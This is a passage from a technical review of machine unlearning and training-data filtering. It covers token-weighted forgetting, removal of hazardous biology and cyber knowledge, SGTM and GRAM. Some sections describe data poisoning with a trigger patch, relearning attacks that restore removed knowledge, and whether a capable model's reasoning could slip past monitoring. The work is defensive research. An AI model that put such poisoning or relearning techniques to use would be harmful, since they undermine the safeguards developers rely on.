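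*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends RUM to vision transformers, a newer architecture than those Zhao and colleagues used. By default, it applies fine-tuning, gradient ascent with a retain term, and SalUn within RUM, citing the earlier gains.

### Worst-case forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, search directly for the examples on which unlearning fails. Each training example has a selection value w_i, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if not. The search has two levels:

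upper level: choose w to minimise Σ w_i · loss_i(θ_w) + γ‖w‖²,

lower level: choose θ_w to minimise Σ [(1 − w_i) · loss_i(θ) − w_i · loss_i(θ)].

The lower level unlearns the selected examples by gradient ascent while training on the rest. The upper level searches for a fixed-size forget set on which the unlearned model still has a low loss. The γ term stabilises the search.

The difficulty is that every change to w changes the unlearned model too, and tracking this effect through training is expensive. In the lower level, Fan and colleagues use only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every parameter moves up or down by a fixed amount. A tiny change in w almost never flips a sign, which means the upper level can treat the unlearned model as fixed. They also let w_i take values between 0 and 1, so that the search can adjust it gradually. The upper-level gradient for example i is then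 simply

loss_i(θ_w) + 2γ · w_i.

In effect, the search unlearns a candidate set, shifts the selection towards the examples with the lowest remaining loss, and repeats.

The worst-case set consists mostly of typical pictures. A classifier retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 got 5.28% of the missing pictures wrong, while one retrained without the worst-case tenth got none of them wrong. The worst-case pictures also contribute little to training. On CIFAR-100, classifiers trained without the worst-case 5% or 10% did better on new pictures than a classifier trained on everything. In a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, a large share of the worst-case set was blonde women, who are easy to classify because blonde hair and being female go together in that data.

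Fan and colleagues also reversed the search to find the "easiest" tenth of CIFAR-10 to forget. The table compares the three forget sets. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over accuracy and a membership inference attack.

| Forget set | Retrained model's error on it | Fine-tuning's gap from retraining | SalUn's gap from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.00% | 1.37 | 24.51 |
| Random | 5.28% | 2.00 | 1.89 |
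| Easiest | 43.18% | 9.10 | 11.94 |

If the aim is to match retraining, the "easiest" set is by far the hardest for fine-tuning. The sets are named according to whether the model stops giving the right answer, and by that standard even exact unlearning fails on the worst-case set. Measured by distance from the retrained model, the results agree with those of Zhao and colleagues, including the reversal for SalUn. Nearly all of SalUn's gap on the worst-case set comes from the attack, which classified 96% of the forgotten pictures as unseen for SalUn and none for the retrained model. A tester who assumed a higher share was better would wrongly conclude that SalUn had done very well.

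Worst-case sets found with one classifier were also hard for other architectures to forget, so the difficulty depends largely on the data. A developer could probably use a smaller model to look for such examples.

### Memorised and typical examples can have the same low loss

An example's loss on the original model measures only the first half of the memorisation formula, which is how well the model does after training on the example. The ordinary truck and the truck labelled as a frog might both end training with a loss of 0.01. If the model had trained without them, the loss might be 0.02 for the ordinary truck and 5 for the mislabelled one. Accuracy on the original model has the same limitation. In the entanglement experiment, the original classifier got every picture in all three forget sets right, while retrained classifiers got 95%, 94% and 77% right.

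Memorised and typical examples need different treatment. If a model has memorised a private photograph, removing its influence can make a large difference, because little else in the data would lead the model to reproduce it. If the photograph is typical, a person who asks for its deletion gains little from aggressive unlearning, which may leave the model further from a retrained one. If the example is a typical nude picture and the developer wants the model to stop producing nudity, the developer has to suppress the whole category, for example by concept erasure, and accept more risk to related pictures. LoReUn would give the memorised photograph and the typical nude the same weight if their losses were equal.

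Li and colleagues propose loss as a less compute-intensive substitute for these measures of difficulty. It's a reasonable substitute for the worst-case search, which also selects examples by their loss, though after unlearning rather than before. The case for using it to measure memorisation is weaker, because memorised and typical pictures can both have a low loss.

The model's average confidence over all training epochs works much better. It is lower for memorised pictures, and Zhao and colleagues found that its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. Using this average in RUM gave similar gains. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* reports that such substitutes improved accuracy by up to 30% and privacy by up to 46% over baseline methods. The benefit faded after repeated rounds of unlearning, once the remaining examples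 differed less in memorisation.

Neither loss nor confidence measures overlap with the retain set. That requires comparing forget and retain examples directly, through their embeddings or gradients.

### What each measure costs

The costs below come from the CIFAR experiments. Those for memorisation are estimates from the relative running times that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Measure | What the developer has to do | Approximate cost |
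|---|---|---|
| Loss | Run the finished model on the forget set | Very little |
| Entanglement | Compute embeddings for the training data | One pass through the data, without training |
| Average confidence | Record confidence throughout training | 17% of a retraining run on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-100 |
| Worst-case search | Run 20 rounds of ten epochs each | About 200 epochs, against 182 for retraining |
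| Memorisation score | Train many models with and without each example | About 950 retraining runs on CIFAR-10, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 |

Exact memorisation scores are therefore infeasible to compute for a large generative model. The worst-case search takes about as much computation as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so it is more useful for testing methods than for guiding them. Average confidence is practical only if the developer planned to record it during the original training. A developer who has to retrain the model to record it could instead leave out the forget set and achieve exact unlearning.

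### Memorised passages in language models

Continuing a passage has no single correct answer, so researchers usually measure a language model's memorisation by how much of a passage it can reproduce. Earlier work averaged this over the forget set. Barbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, argue that the average can hide passages that the model still remembers.

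They suggest comparing each passage's score with the average for text the model never saw. If that average is 30%, they would treat a forgotten passage that still scores above 60% as extractable. Suppose 90 passages in a forget set score 25% after unlearning and ten score 75%. The set's average is 30%, the same as for unseen text, yet someone could still extract ten of the passages.

Barbulescu and Triantafillou also warn against forgetting a passage "too well", because someone with access to the model's parameters may then be able to extract it easily. One plausible reason is that an unusually low probability marks the passage as something the developer tried to remove. To avoid this, they control unlearning separately for each passage. Zhao and colleagues describe this method as unlearning only the most memorised examples, and hope to see RUM adapted to language models too.

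A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it in Feldman's sense. For example, it can continue a list of consecutive numbers perfectly without having seen that list. But the memorisation score can be too low when data is repeated. If a private letter appears a hundred times in the training data, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores near zero even if the model can recite the letter. To apply the formula to web data, a developer would have to remove all the copies together.

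### Predicting difficulty in generative models

Fan and colleagues tried their worst-case search on Stable Diffusion, using 100 prompts that combined ten objects with ten painting styles. They looked for the ten prompts whose noise predictions ESD changed least. After ESD, the model still produced images much like the original model's for these prompts, which included horses in the style of Van Gogh, but not for randomly chosen ones.

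This suggests that some prompts are harder to erase than others, just as some pictures are harder for a classifier to forget. But the evidence consists of example images, and the final unlearning used a step size about 33 times smaller than the search did, so stronger unlearning might have erased the harder prompts too. The experiment also had no retrained model for comparison, so it can't show whether the model had memorised these paintings or could combine a familiar horse with a familiar style.

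*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) uses signals from inside the model to predict how hard each example will be to unlearn. It criticises earlier studies of image classifiers for identifying hard examples only after unlearning. This is fair for indicators such as the number of unlearning steps an example needs, but a developer can measure memorisation, entanglement and loss beforehand. If a score based on the finished model can separate memorised examples from typical ones, it would be most useful to a developer who has no training record and lacks the resources to retrain.

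## Choosing which words in a text to forget

A model that has memorised a passage would have predicted many of its words without training on it. In a paper about a dangerous virus, most tokens are articles, prepositions, punctuation and ordinary scientific phrases, and relatively few carry the information a developer wants to remove. Gradient ascent on the whole passage makes every token less likely, so the model also gets worse at writing ordinary sentences.

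The loss for a text is a sum over its tokens, so a developer can give each token its own weight:

L_forget = Σ w_t · log p_t.

Here p_t is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. Training minimises the sum, which lowers the probability of heavily weighted tokens most. Setting every w_t to 1 gives ordinary gradient ascent. Zhou and colleagues choose the tokens using labels from another language model, and such labels could also help filter tokens before training. Most of the methods below instead calculate the weights from the model being unlearned.

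### Weights from a token's probability

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA), introduced in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, corrects a problem that follows from the derivative of a logarithm:

gradient of log p_t = (1 / p_t) · gradient of p_t.

The factor 1/p_t is 1.25 for a token with a probability of 0.8 and 1,000 for one with a probability of 0.001. Tokens that the model has already forgotten can therefore dominate the update. WGA counteracts this with the weight

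w_t = p_t^α.

An α of 1 would cancel the factor exactly. The TOFU experiments used values of 5 or 7, so a token with a very low probability contributes almost nothing.

On the 5% TOFU task with Phi-1.5, a small language model, gradient ascent reduced model utility from 0.52 to zero, while WGA kept it at 0.51. Both methods included a retain term. The paper also measures extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer to complete the rest exactly. WGA lowered extraction strength from 0.56 to 0.02 for the forgotten authors, but also from 0.44 to 0.30 for the authors it was meant to keep.

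The same paper applies NPO's multiplier to individual tokens. Every token starts with a weight of 1, so at first the method doesn't distinguish between words.

The weight's effect also depends on whether the gradient passes through it. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) treats the weight as a fixed number at each step, so the gradient does not. If the gradient does pass through, training minimises p^α · log p, which is lowest at p = e^(−1/α). With α = 5, this is 0.82, so training would leave the token very likely and would even raise its probability if it started lower. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) lets the gradient pass through the weight and points out that smaller exponents suppress tokens further. With α = 0.2, the minimum is at p = 0.007.

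### Why weighting by loss is weighting by probability

For a single token, as for a picture, LoReUn's weight before normalisation is a power of the probability:

exp(−loss / τ) = exp(log p / τ) = p^(1/τ).

This is WGA's weight with α = 1/τ, so an exponent of 5 corresponds to a temperature of 0.2. The remaining difference is that LoReUn divides the weights by their total. WGA does not, so its total shrinks as the model forgets.

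The identity also shows what a developer loses by giving a whole text one weight. The losses of its tokens add up, so the weight is a product:

exp(−Σ loss_t / τ) = p_1^(1/τ) · p_2^(1/τ) · … · p_T^(1/τ).

Suppose a passage contains two private facts and the model forgets the first, so that the probability of its key word falls from 0.8 to 0.1. At τ = 0.2, the weight of the whole passage falls by a factor of 8⁵, or about 33,000, and the model almost stops unlearning the second fact. With token weights, only the first key word loses its weight. Experiments in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* fit this reasoning. As the exponent rose, weights for whole examples or batches became much less effective at removing knowledge, and token weights gave a better balance between forgetting and retention.

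### SatImp

A token's probability indicates saturation (how much forgetting remains) but not importance (whether the token matters). To study importance, the same paper used hand-made labels of the key words in TOFU's answers, with four people reviewing each answer. Key words got a weight of 0.7 and other words 0.3.

On the 1% task with Llama 2 7B, multiplying these weights by a saturation weight kept more knowledge of the retained authors than using the saturation weight alone, with an extraction strength of 0.43 instead of 0.39. It also removed slightly less knowledge of the forgotten authors, whose extraction strength was 0.065 instead of 0.057.

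Labelling every forget text by hand would take too long. The key words tended to have lower probabilities than the other words in the same answer, so the final method, SatImp, uses 1 − p as a substitute for importance:

w_t = p_t^a · (1 − p_t)^b, with a = 5 and b = 1.

As Koh and colleagues note, this weight is largest at p = 5/6, or about 0.83.

Suppose a model has learned a family's recipe and the developer wants it to forget the sentence "The secret ingredient is cardamom." With invented probabilities, the two methods give these weights:

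| Token | Probability | WGA, p⁵ | SatImp, p⁵(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| secret | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.039 |
| ingredient | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| cardamom | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.066 |

WGA gives the secret, "cardamom", the lowest weight, while SatImp gives it the highest, with "The" close behind. The push on the model's score for a token is the token's weight times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. "Cardamom" therefore gets 53% of the total push under gradient ascent, 34% under WGA and 61% under SatImp.

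WGA is therefore worse than gradient ascent at singling out the secret at first, but better later. Once the probability of "cardamom" has fallen to 0.1, gradient ascent pushes it down 4.5 times as hard as at the start, while WGA has almost stopped pushing it down.

SatImp is also worse at finding secrets than it looks in the table. If the model had given "cardamom" a probability of 0.3, the word's weight would be 0.0017, less than a fifth of the weight for "is". SatImp would do little to make the model forget the word, even though the model could still reveal the secret about three times in ten.

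On the 10% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B, SatImp retained slightly more than WGA (extraction strength 0.67 against 0.65) and forgot slightly less (0.015 against 0.003). Both methods had a forget quality near zero, so their models were still easy to distinguish statistically from a retrained one. The paper argues that forget quality is a poor measure because a model can forget more thoroughly than a retrained one. Forgetting more may be acceptable for weapons knowledge, but unlearning originally meant matching a retrained model.

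### Stopping in time and choosing the right words

Yüce and colleagues tested how well different weights pick out the key words in TOFU's answers. They measured how often a key word gets a higher weight than another word from the same answer, where guessing would give 50%. WGA's weights scored 33%, and the 1 − p weight scored about 67%. Koh and colleagues also found that WGA did no better than guessing.

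WGA nevertheless unlearns fairly well. Yüce and colleagues had a language model judge answers to reworded questions. They scored each method by the percentage of targeted knowledge it removed, minus the percentage lost of the knowledge it was meant to keep. On a small Llama model, gradient ascent restricted to correctly labelled key words scored 39.5, while WGA scored 41.5 without any labels. Combining the labels with a loss that weakens as forgetting proceeds raised the score to 86.2. Good labels help a great deal, but only if the loss weakens in time. Each score comes from a single run.

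Entropy offers another way to find key words without labels. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary:

H_t = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every possible next token v.

Entropy is low after "The secret ingredient", where the next word is almost certainly "is", and higher after "The secret ingredient is", where many words are possible. Koh and colleagues weighted tokens by entropy and found that this identified key words better than the other methods they tested. Yüce and colleagues found it no better than 1 − p. Entropy is likely to miss the facts that a model has memorised best, because the model predicts those with near certainty too.

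Yüce and colleagues also learn the weights during unlearning. They consider a token safe to forget if the model can lose it without getting worse on retained text. A simple scoring function uses the model's activations to give each token a weight between 0 and 1, and training alternates between improving this function and updating the model. The weights ranked key words correctly 75% of the time, and unlearning scored 78.1. Niu and colleagues similarly use retained data to set one weight for each whole example.

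### Token-level attribution

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, estimate a token's importance by hiding part of the text before it. Their method, TokenUnlearn, works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and record the probability of each token.
2. Mask the nouns in the question, or the noun phrases in a passage that has no question, and run the model again. The attribution score is Δ_t = |log p_t(original) − log p_t(masked)|.
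3. Calculate each token's entropy, rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1 within the text, and combine them as φ_t = 0.7 · Δ_t + 0.3 · H_t.
4. Apply an existing unlearning method only to the 20% of tokens with the highest φ. A softer version keeps every token, with weights proportional to exp(φ_t / 0.5).

If hiding "secret" and "ingredient" reduces the probability of "cardamom" from 0.8 to 0.05, the attribution score of "cardamom" before rescaling is log 16, or about 2.8. A word whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9 scores about 0.1.

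Wu and Zhou added this selection to gradient ascent, WGA, NPO and RMU. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B, selecting tokens for gradient ascent raised extraction strength for retained authors from 0.42 to 0.63 and lowered it for forgotten authors from 0.16 to 0.07. The gains were smaller for WGA, which already weights each token. Its extraction strength rose from 0.64 to 0.68 for retained authors and fell from 0.13 to 0.09 for forgotten ones.

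They also tested the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. This table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3 8B, a newer model, answered correctly after unlearning, first with the original method and then with the selected 20% of tokens. Before unlearning, the model scored 75.9% in biology, 54.3% in cybersecurity and 66.3% on MMLU.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
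| Gradient ascent | 49.3 → 47.2 | 33.6 → 31.6 | 56.2 → 58.6 |
| WGA | 43.1 → 41.5 | 28.7 → 26.0 | 58.2 → 60.4 |
| NPO | 42.6 → 40.8 | 28.0 → 25.4 | 57.1 → 61.6 |
| RMU | 42.4 → 42.0 | 30.2 → 26.2 | 57.5 → 62.3 |

Token selection did better in every comparison, but it improved forgetting in biology by at most 2.1 points, and scores after unlearning are still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The RMU baseline also seems weak. It lowered the MMLU score by 8.8 points here, but by only one or two points in Li and colleagues' original tests on other models. Yüce and colleagues found that RMU became highly competitive on TOFU once they tuned it properly, so some of the gains from newer methods may reflect poorly tuned baselines.

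The softer version did not always help. With Llama 2 7B, it lowered WGA's MMLU score by 1.6 points, and with gradient ascent the model kept 1.1 points more biology knowledge. One possible reason is that the soft weights add up to 1 however long the text is, which weakens the forget term relative to the retain term.

Wu and Zhou also prove that dropping uninformative tokens reduces noise in the update. The proof assumes that on average those tokens contribute nothing to forgetting. This assumption is plausible for "is" in the cardamom sentence, but less certain for the tokens dropped from a long technical passage.

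### Other tests on hazardous knowledge

Most of the detailed evidence for token weighting comes from fictional biographies. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* used only TOFU, a benchmark of such biographies, in its main experiments on WGA. Yüce and colleagues used both TOFU and RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures.

In SatImp's first test on WMDP, reported in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, it lowered the biology score from 64.6% to 24.7% and the cybersecurity score from 39.2% to 24.6%, both about what guessing would give. The model's general ability also fell. Its MMLU score dropped from 58.5% to 32.0%, a loss of nearly four fifths of its score above guessing. WGA did slightly worse on MMLU, at 29.6%.

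To compare the methods more fairly, Koh and colleagues chose a version of each that lowered MMLU from 45% to about 35%. Biology scores fell from 53.0% to 39.8% with gradient ascent, 38.7% with WGA, 40.6% with SatImp and 36.5% with entropy weighting. SatImp therefore removed less biology knowledge than unweighted gradient ascent. NPO, which weights whole texts, lowered the score to 37.3%, more than either WGA or SatImp did.

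### When no single word is dangerous

The key information in a TOFU answer is often one name or occupation, but a hazardous procedure may depend on the order, timing or combination of ordinary steps. For example, a baker's secret could be to "add the eggs before the flour and rest the dough overnight", where every word also appears in many other recipes.

None of these methods can reliably find such a secret. Probability and entropy describe one position at a time. Masking nouns may miss the importance of "before", and Wu and Zhou acknowledge that their scores are less precise when a text expresses facts without explicit nouns. The weights learned by the method of Yüce and colleagues could even keep the model from forgetting the crucial words, because suppressing "before" or "overnight" may damage retained text. Yüce and colleagues concede that the division between words to forget and words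 to keep may be only approximate in natural language. A method such as RMU has an advantage for this kind of knowledge because it disrupts the model's processing of the whole passage.

Even when the right word is chosen, unlearning it may not remove the knowledge. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so when "cardamom" becomes less likely, other tokens must become more likely, and these may include a misspelling or a description of the same spice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that gradient ascent and NPO may appear to work only because they shift probability in this way, without removing the knowledge. Wu and Zhou add that changing only a few tokens may leave traces that an attacker could recover through relearning, though they did not test this.

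## Finding the harmful data, and labelling it during training

Most methods so far start from a forget set, so someone must first find the harmful data. For LAION-5B, this meant using lists from child-protection organisations, which contain only images that somebody has reported. For dangerous knowledge, developers usually have to build their own detector.

### How developers find it

The detector that needs the least compute is a list of keywords. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to help keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. They had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and needed no further check.

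A small classifier can check the documents that a keyword list flags, because the list can't distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a leaflet about vaccination. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned such a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. In the final stage of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model.

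Developers can catch nearly all hazardous documents if they accept many false alarms. The classifier in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) finds 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even at that rate, filtering would leave 20,000 hazardous documents in a dataset that began with a million.

A developer can also work backwards from a bad output. *Delta-Influence* (2024) finds data that an attacker has poisoned by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. It needs as little as one test example on which the model misbehaves. Retraining without the examples it found removed several kinds of poisoning. This approach suits harm that someone has already noticed and that comes from a limited set of examples. It would be much less useful for tracing knowledge of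 virology, which comes from thousands of papers, most of them harmless.

### When part of the harmful data is missed

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer finds only some of the bad data. They manipulated the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they put a small white patch in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label. A classifier trained on these pictures assigns that label to any picture with the patch. In the confusion test, they labelled half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats.

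They then retrained from scratch without the manipulated pictures that the developer was assumed to have found. In the confusion test, the classifier improved steadily as the developer found more of them. In the poisoning test, it didn't improve when the developer had found less than 80%. With 80% found, the remaining 100 patched pictures, or one in 500 training pictures, are still enough to teach the classifier to respond to the patch.

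Exact unlearning is therefore the wrong target when the forget set is incomplete, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also points out. The missed examples count as retained data, so a retain term trains the model on the same material that the forget term is meant to remove. Most of the approximate methods that Goel and colleagues tried failed on poisoning for this reason.

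Selective synaptic dampening was the exception. It computes a ratio for each parameter:

r_i = importance of parameter i for the forget set / importance of parameter i for the retain set.

A parameter's importance is how sensitive the loss is to it. The method shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios and does no further training. It removed the effect of the patch when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned pictures, but accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures fell by about nine points, from 90.5%. In the confusion test, it didn't help at all.

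Goel and colleagues think poisoning depends on a few parameters, while confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. This fits their measurements, in which some parameters had ratios as high as 800 in the poisoning test but none reached 200 in the confusion test. Dangerous biology probably resembles the confusion test more, because it overlaps so much with ordinary biology.

These experiments are also easier than real cases because the pictures found were a random sample of the manipulated ones. A keyword list misses documents that use code names or another language, so the documents it finds may reveal little about them.

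More recent methods can work with less of the harmful data identified. Redirection for Erasing Memory (Schoepf and colleagues, 2025) adds new neurons to a trained model and concentrates the unwanted knowledge there. Shilov and colleagues report that it still works when the developer has found only half of the harmful examples.

### Leaving whole documents out

A developer who can label the data before training can leave out the harmful documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Their stronger filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training. They replaced the removed text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

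The models were tested on harder versions of WMDP's biology questions, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the originals. When they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing four options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't visibly reduce general knowledge. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it removed less of the hazardous knowledge than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text.

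Filtering's main advantage is its resistance to relearning. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training could. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't bring back the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

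The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with putting the abstracts in the prompt.

Filtering may also be less effective against other kinds of harm. Earlier studies found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. Nudity in image models may be more like a tendency, which might help explain why filtering didn't stop Stable Diffusion 2.0 from producing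 nude images.

### Leaving out single tokens

Filtering whole documents discards their harmless parts and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the model's knowledge of biology.

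They labelled the tokens in four steps:

1. Run sample texts through an existing language model and use a sparse autoencoder to pick out 600 features that relate to medicine.
2. Label a token as medical if it strongly activates at least two of those features.
3. Extend the label to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
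4. Train a small classifier on these labels and run it over the whole training set.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. During training, the loss leaves out the tokens labelled medical, so the model doesn't learn to predict them. These tokens can either stay in the model's input or be replaced with a placeholder.

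Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much ordinary training would produce the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, replacing the tokens made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for filtering documents. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its knowledge of biology fell slightly. Token filtering also kept more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

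It was also easier to teach the model trained with placeholders to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, it declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents often refused both kinds.

Filtering quickly became less effective when Rathi and Radford added random labelling errors. They could compensate by removing more tokens, but the model then performed worse on everything else. The best classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels about 11% of the time. Token classifiers learned well from rough labels for whole documents or sentences, so a developer may not need a sparse autoencoder that covers the subject.

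### Selective Gradient Masking

When a filter misses harmful text, the model learns from that text as usual. Shilov and colleagues designed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to limit the damage from these misses. It builds on an earlier method, gradient routing. The model trains on all the data, but SGTM steers what it learns from harmful text into parameters that the developer can later erase.

The developer first reserves a small part of each layer. In the larger of two experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token separately. A classifier then sorts the training data into text it considers harmful, text it is confident is harmless, and unlabelled text. Training handles them differently:

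1. For harmful text, the whole model makes its predictions and the program computes the gradient for every parameter. It then sets the gradient of the ordinary parameters to zero, so that only the reserved ones change.
2. For text labelled harmless, the program temporarily sets the reserved parameters to zero. Only the ordinary parameters change, and they learn to work without the reserved ones.
3. For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally, and every parameter can change.
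4. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Some harmful text inevitably ends up in the unlabelled group. Training on the labelled examples has already stored information about the subject in the reserved parameters, so the model uses those parameters when it processes similar text, and the new text mostly changes them too. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested it on a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Unmasked Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than English text did. But both languages changed the ordinary parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the gradients doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish remained.

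The model retained little Spanish even when the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. It knew about as much as a model trained normally on 965,000 tokens of Spanish. That is a leakage of 0.7%, whereas everything a filter misses counts as leaked. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish and English have few words in common, which probably makes them far easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary biology.

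Shilov and colleagues therefore also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

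| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improve general knowledge because the freed training time goes to other articles. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it damaged knowledge of related subjects much more than the weak filter did. At any given level of performance on other subjects, SGTM still left less biology knowledge than either filter.

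With further training on biology, the SGTM model took 350 steps to match an unfiltered model. A strictly filtered model also took 350, while a model treated with RMU took only 50. Some of the SGTM model's resistance to relearning reflected its weaker general knowledge. It took about as long to relearn biology as a weakly filtered model with equally weak general knowledge, although it improved faster at first.

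With perfect labels, filtering keeps harmful knowledge out of a model as well as SGTM does, and it damages retained knowledge less. The case for SGTM therefore depends on how much harmful data the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured loss on text instead of testing for dangerous skills.

### One removable module per subject

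SGTM could in principle give a developer two models from one training run, with vetted biologists using the version from before the reserved parameters are erased. But with the settings in the table, that version also learned biology very inefficiently. Looser masking improved it but made the later removal less complete.

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) are designed for this use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a language model. For an input h, the output of that part of the layer is

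output = core(h) + Σ m_i · module_i(h),

where m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and always learns, while the core and other shared parameters learn from only some of the batches, half of them in the main experiment. On general text, the shared parameters always learn, and a random module is sometimes on as well, so that the core works with or without it. To withdraw a subject from a user, the developer turns off its module.

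The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained separately on filtered data, one with none of these subjects and four with one each. A single GRAM training run produced a model that came close to all five. GRAM also worked with several modules on at once, so four modules allow 16 combinations.

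A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were correct. It trains a core model without the sensitive subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject. GRAM did better when labels were missing and when the developer combined subjects, which made the add-ons interfere with each other.

Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels to test the effect of missing ones. When text is unlabelled, GRAM turns on all the modules and trains everything. To measure how much knowledge of the removed subjects remained, the researchers compared each model's loss with an ordinary model's during training. GRAM's loss matched the ordinary model's 60% of the way through training, while the losses for filtering and the add-ons matched it at 85%. Absorption is the likely reason, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly.

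Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the unwanted subjects more effectively as models grew. They suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, which filtering can't prevent, while larger ones learn more of the subject. The evidence is weakest at 2 and 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each size. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to their settings.

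GRAM resisted relearning much better than an unlearning method applied after training, but the attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified that the results hold at the scale of leading models or in production. Using GRAM in either setting would take significant engineering effort, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

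### Could a capable model fill the gap?

Rathi and Radford themselves raise the most serious objection to filtering. It has become more effective as models have grown, but that trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from material it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts shows that even a modest model can use information it never learned. A stronger model might also use harmless knowledge to work out what is missing, as in Bogen and colleagues' example of the chemistry curriculum. GRAM and SGTM have the same problem, since they too leave the harmless knowledge in place.

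Rathi and Radford reply that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject before answering. If it writes out its reasoning, a monitoring system has much more text in which to detect the danger. This argument is good when a company runs the model itself, but not when people have downloaded it.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search for the information themselves, which limits how much the model adds. This is plausible for a fact in an abstract, but less convincing if the difficult part is combining twenty papers into a working procedure.

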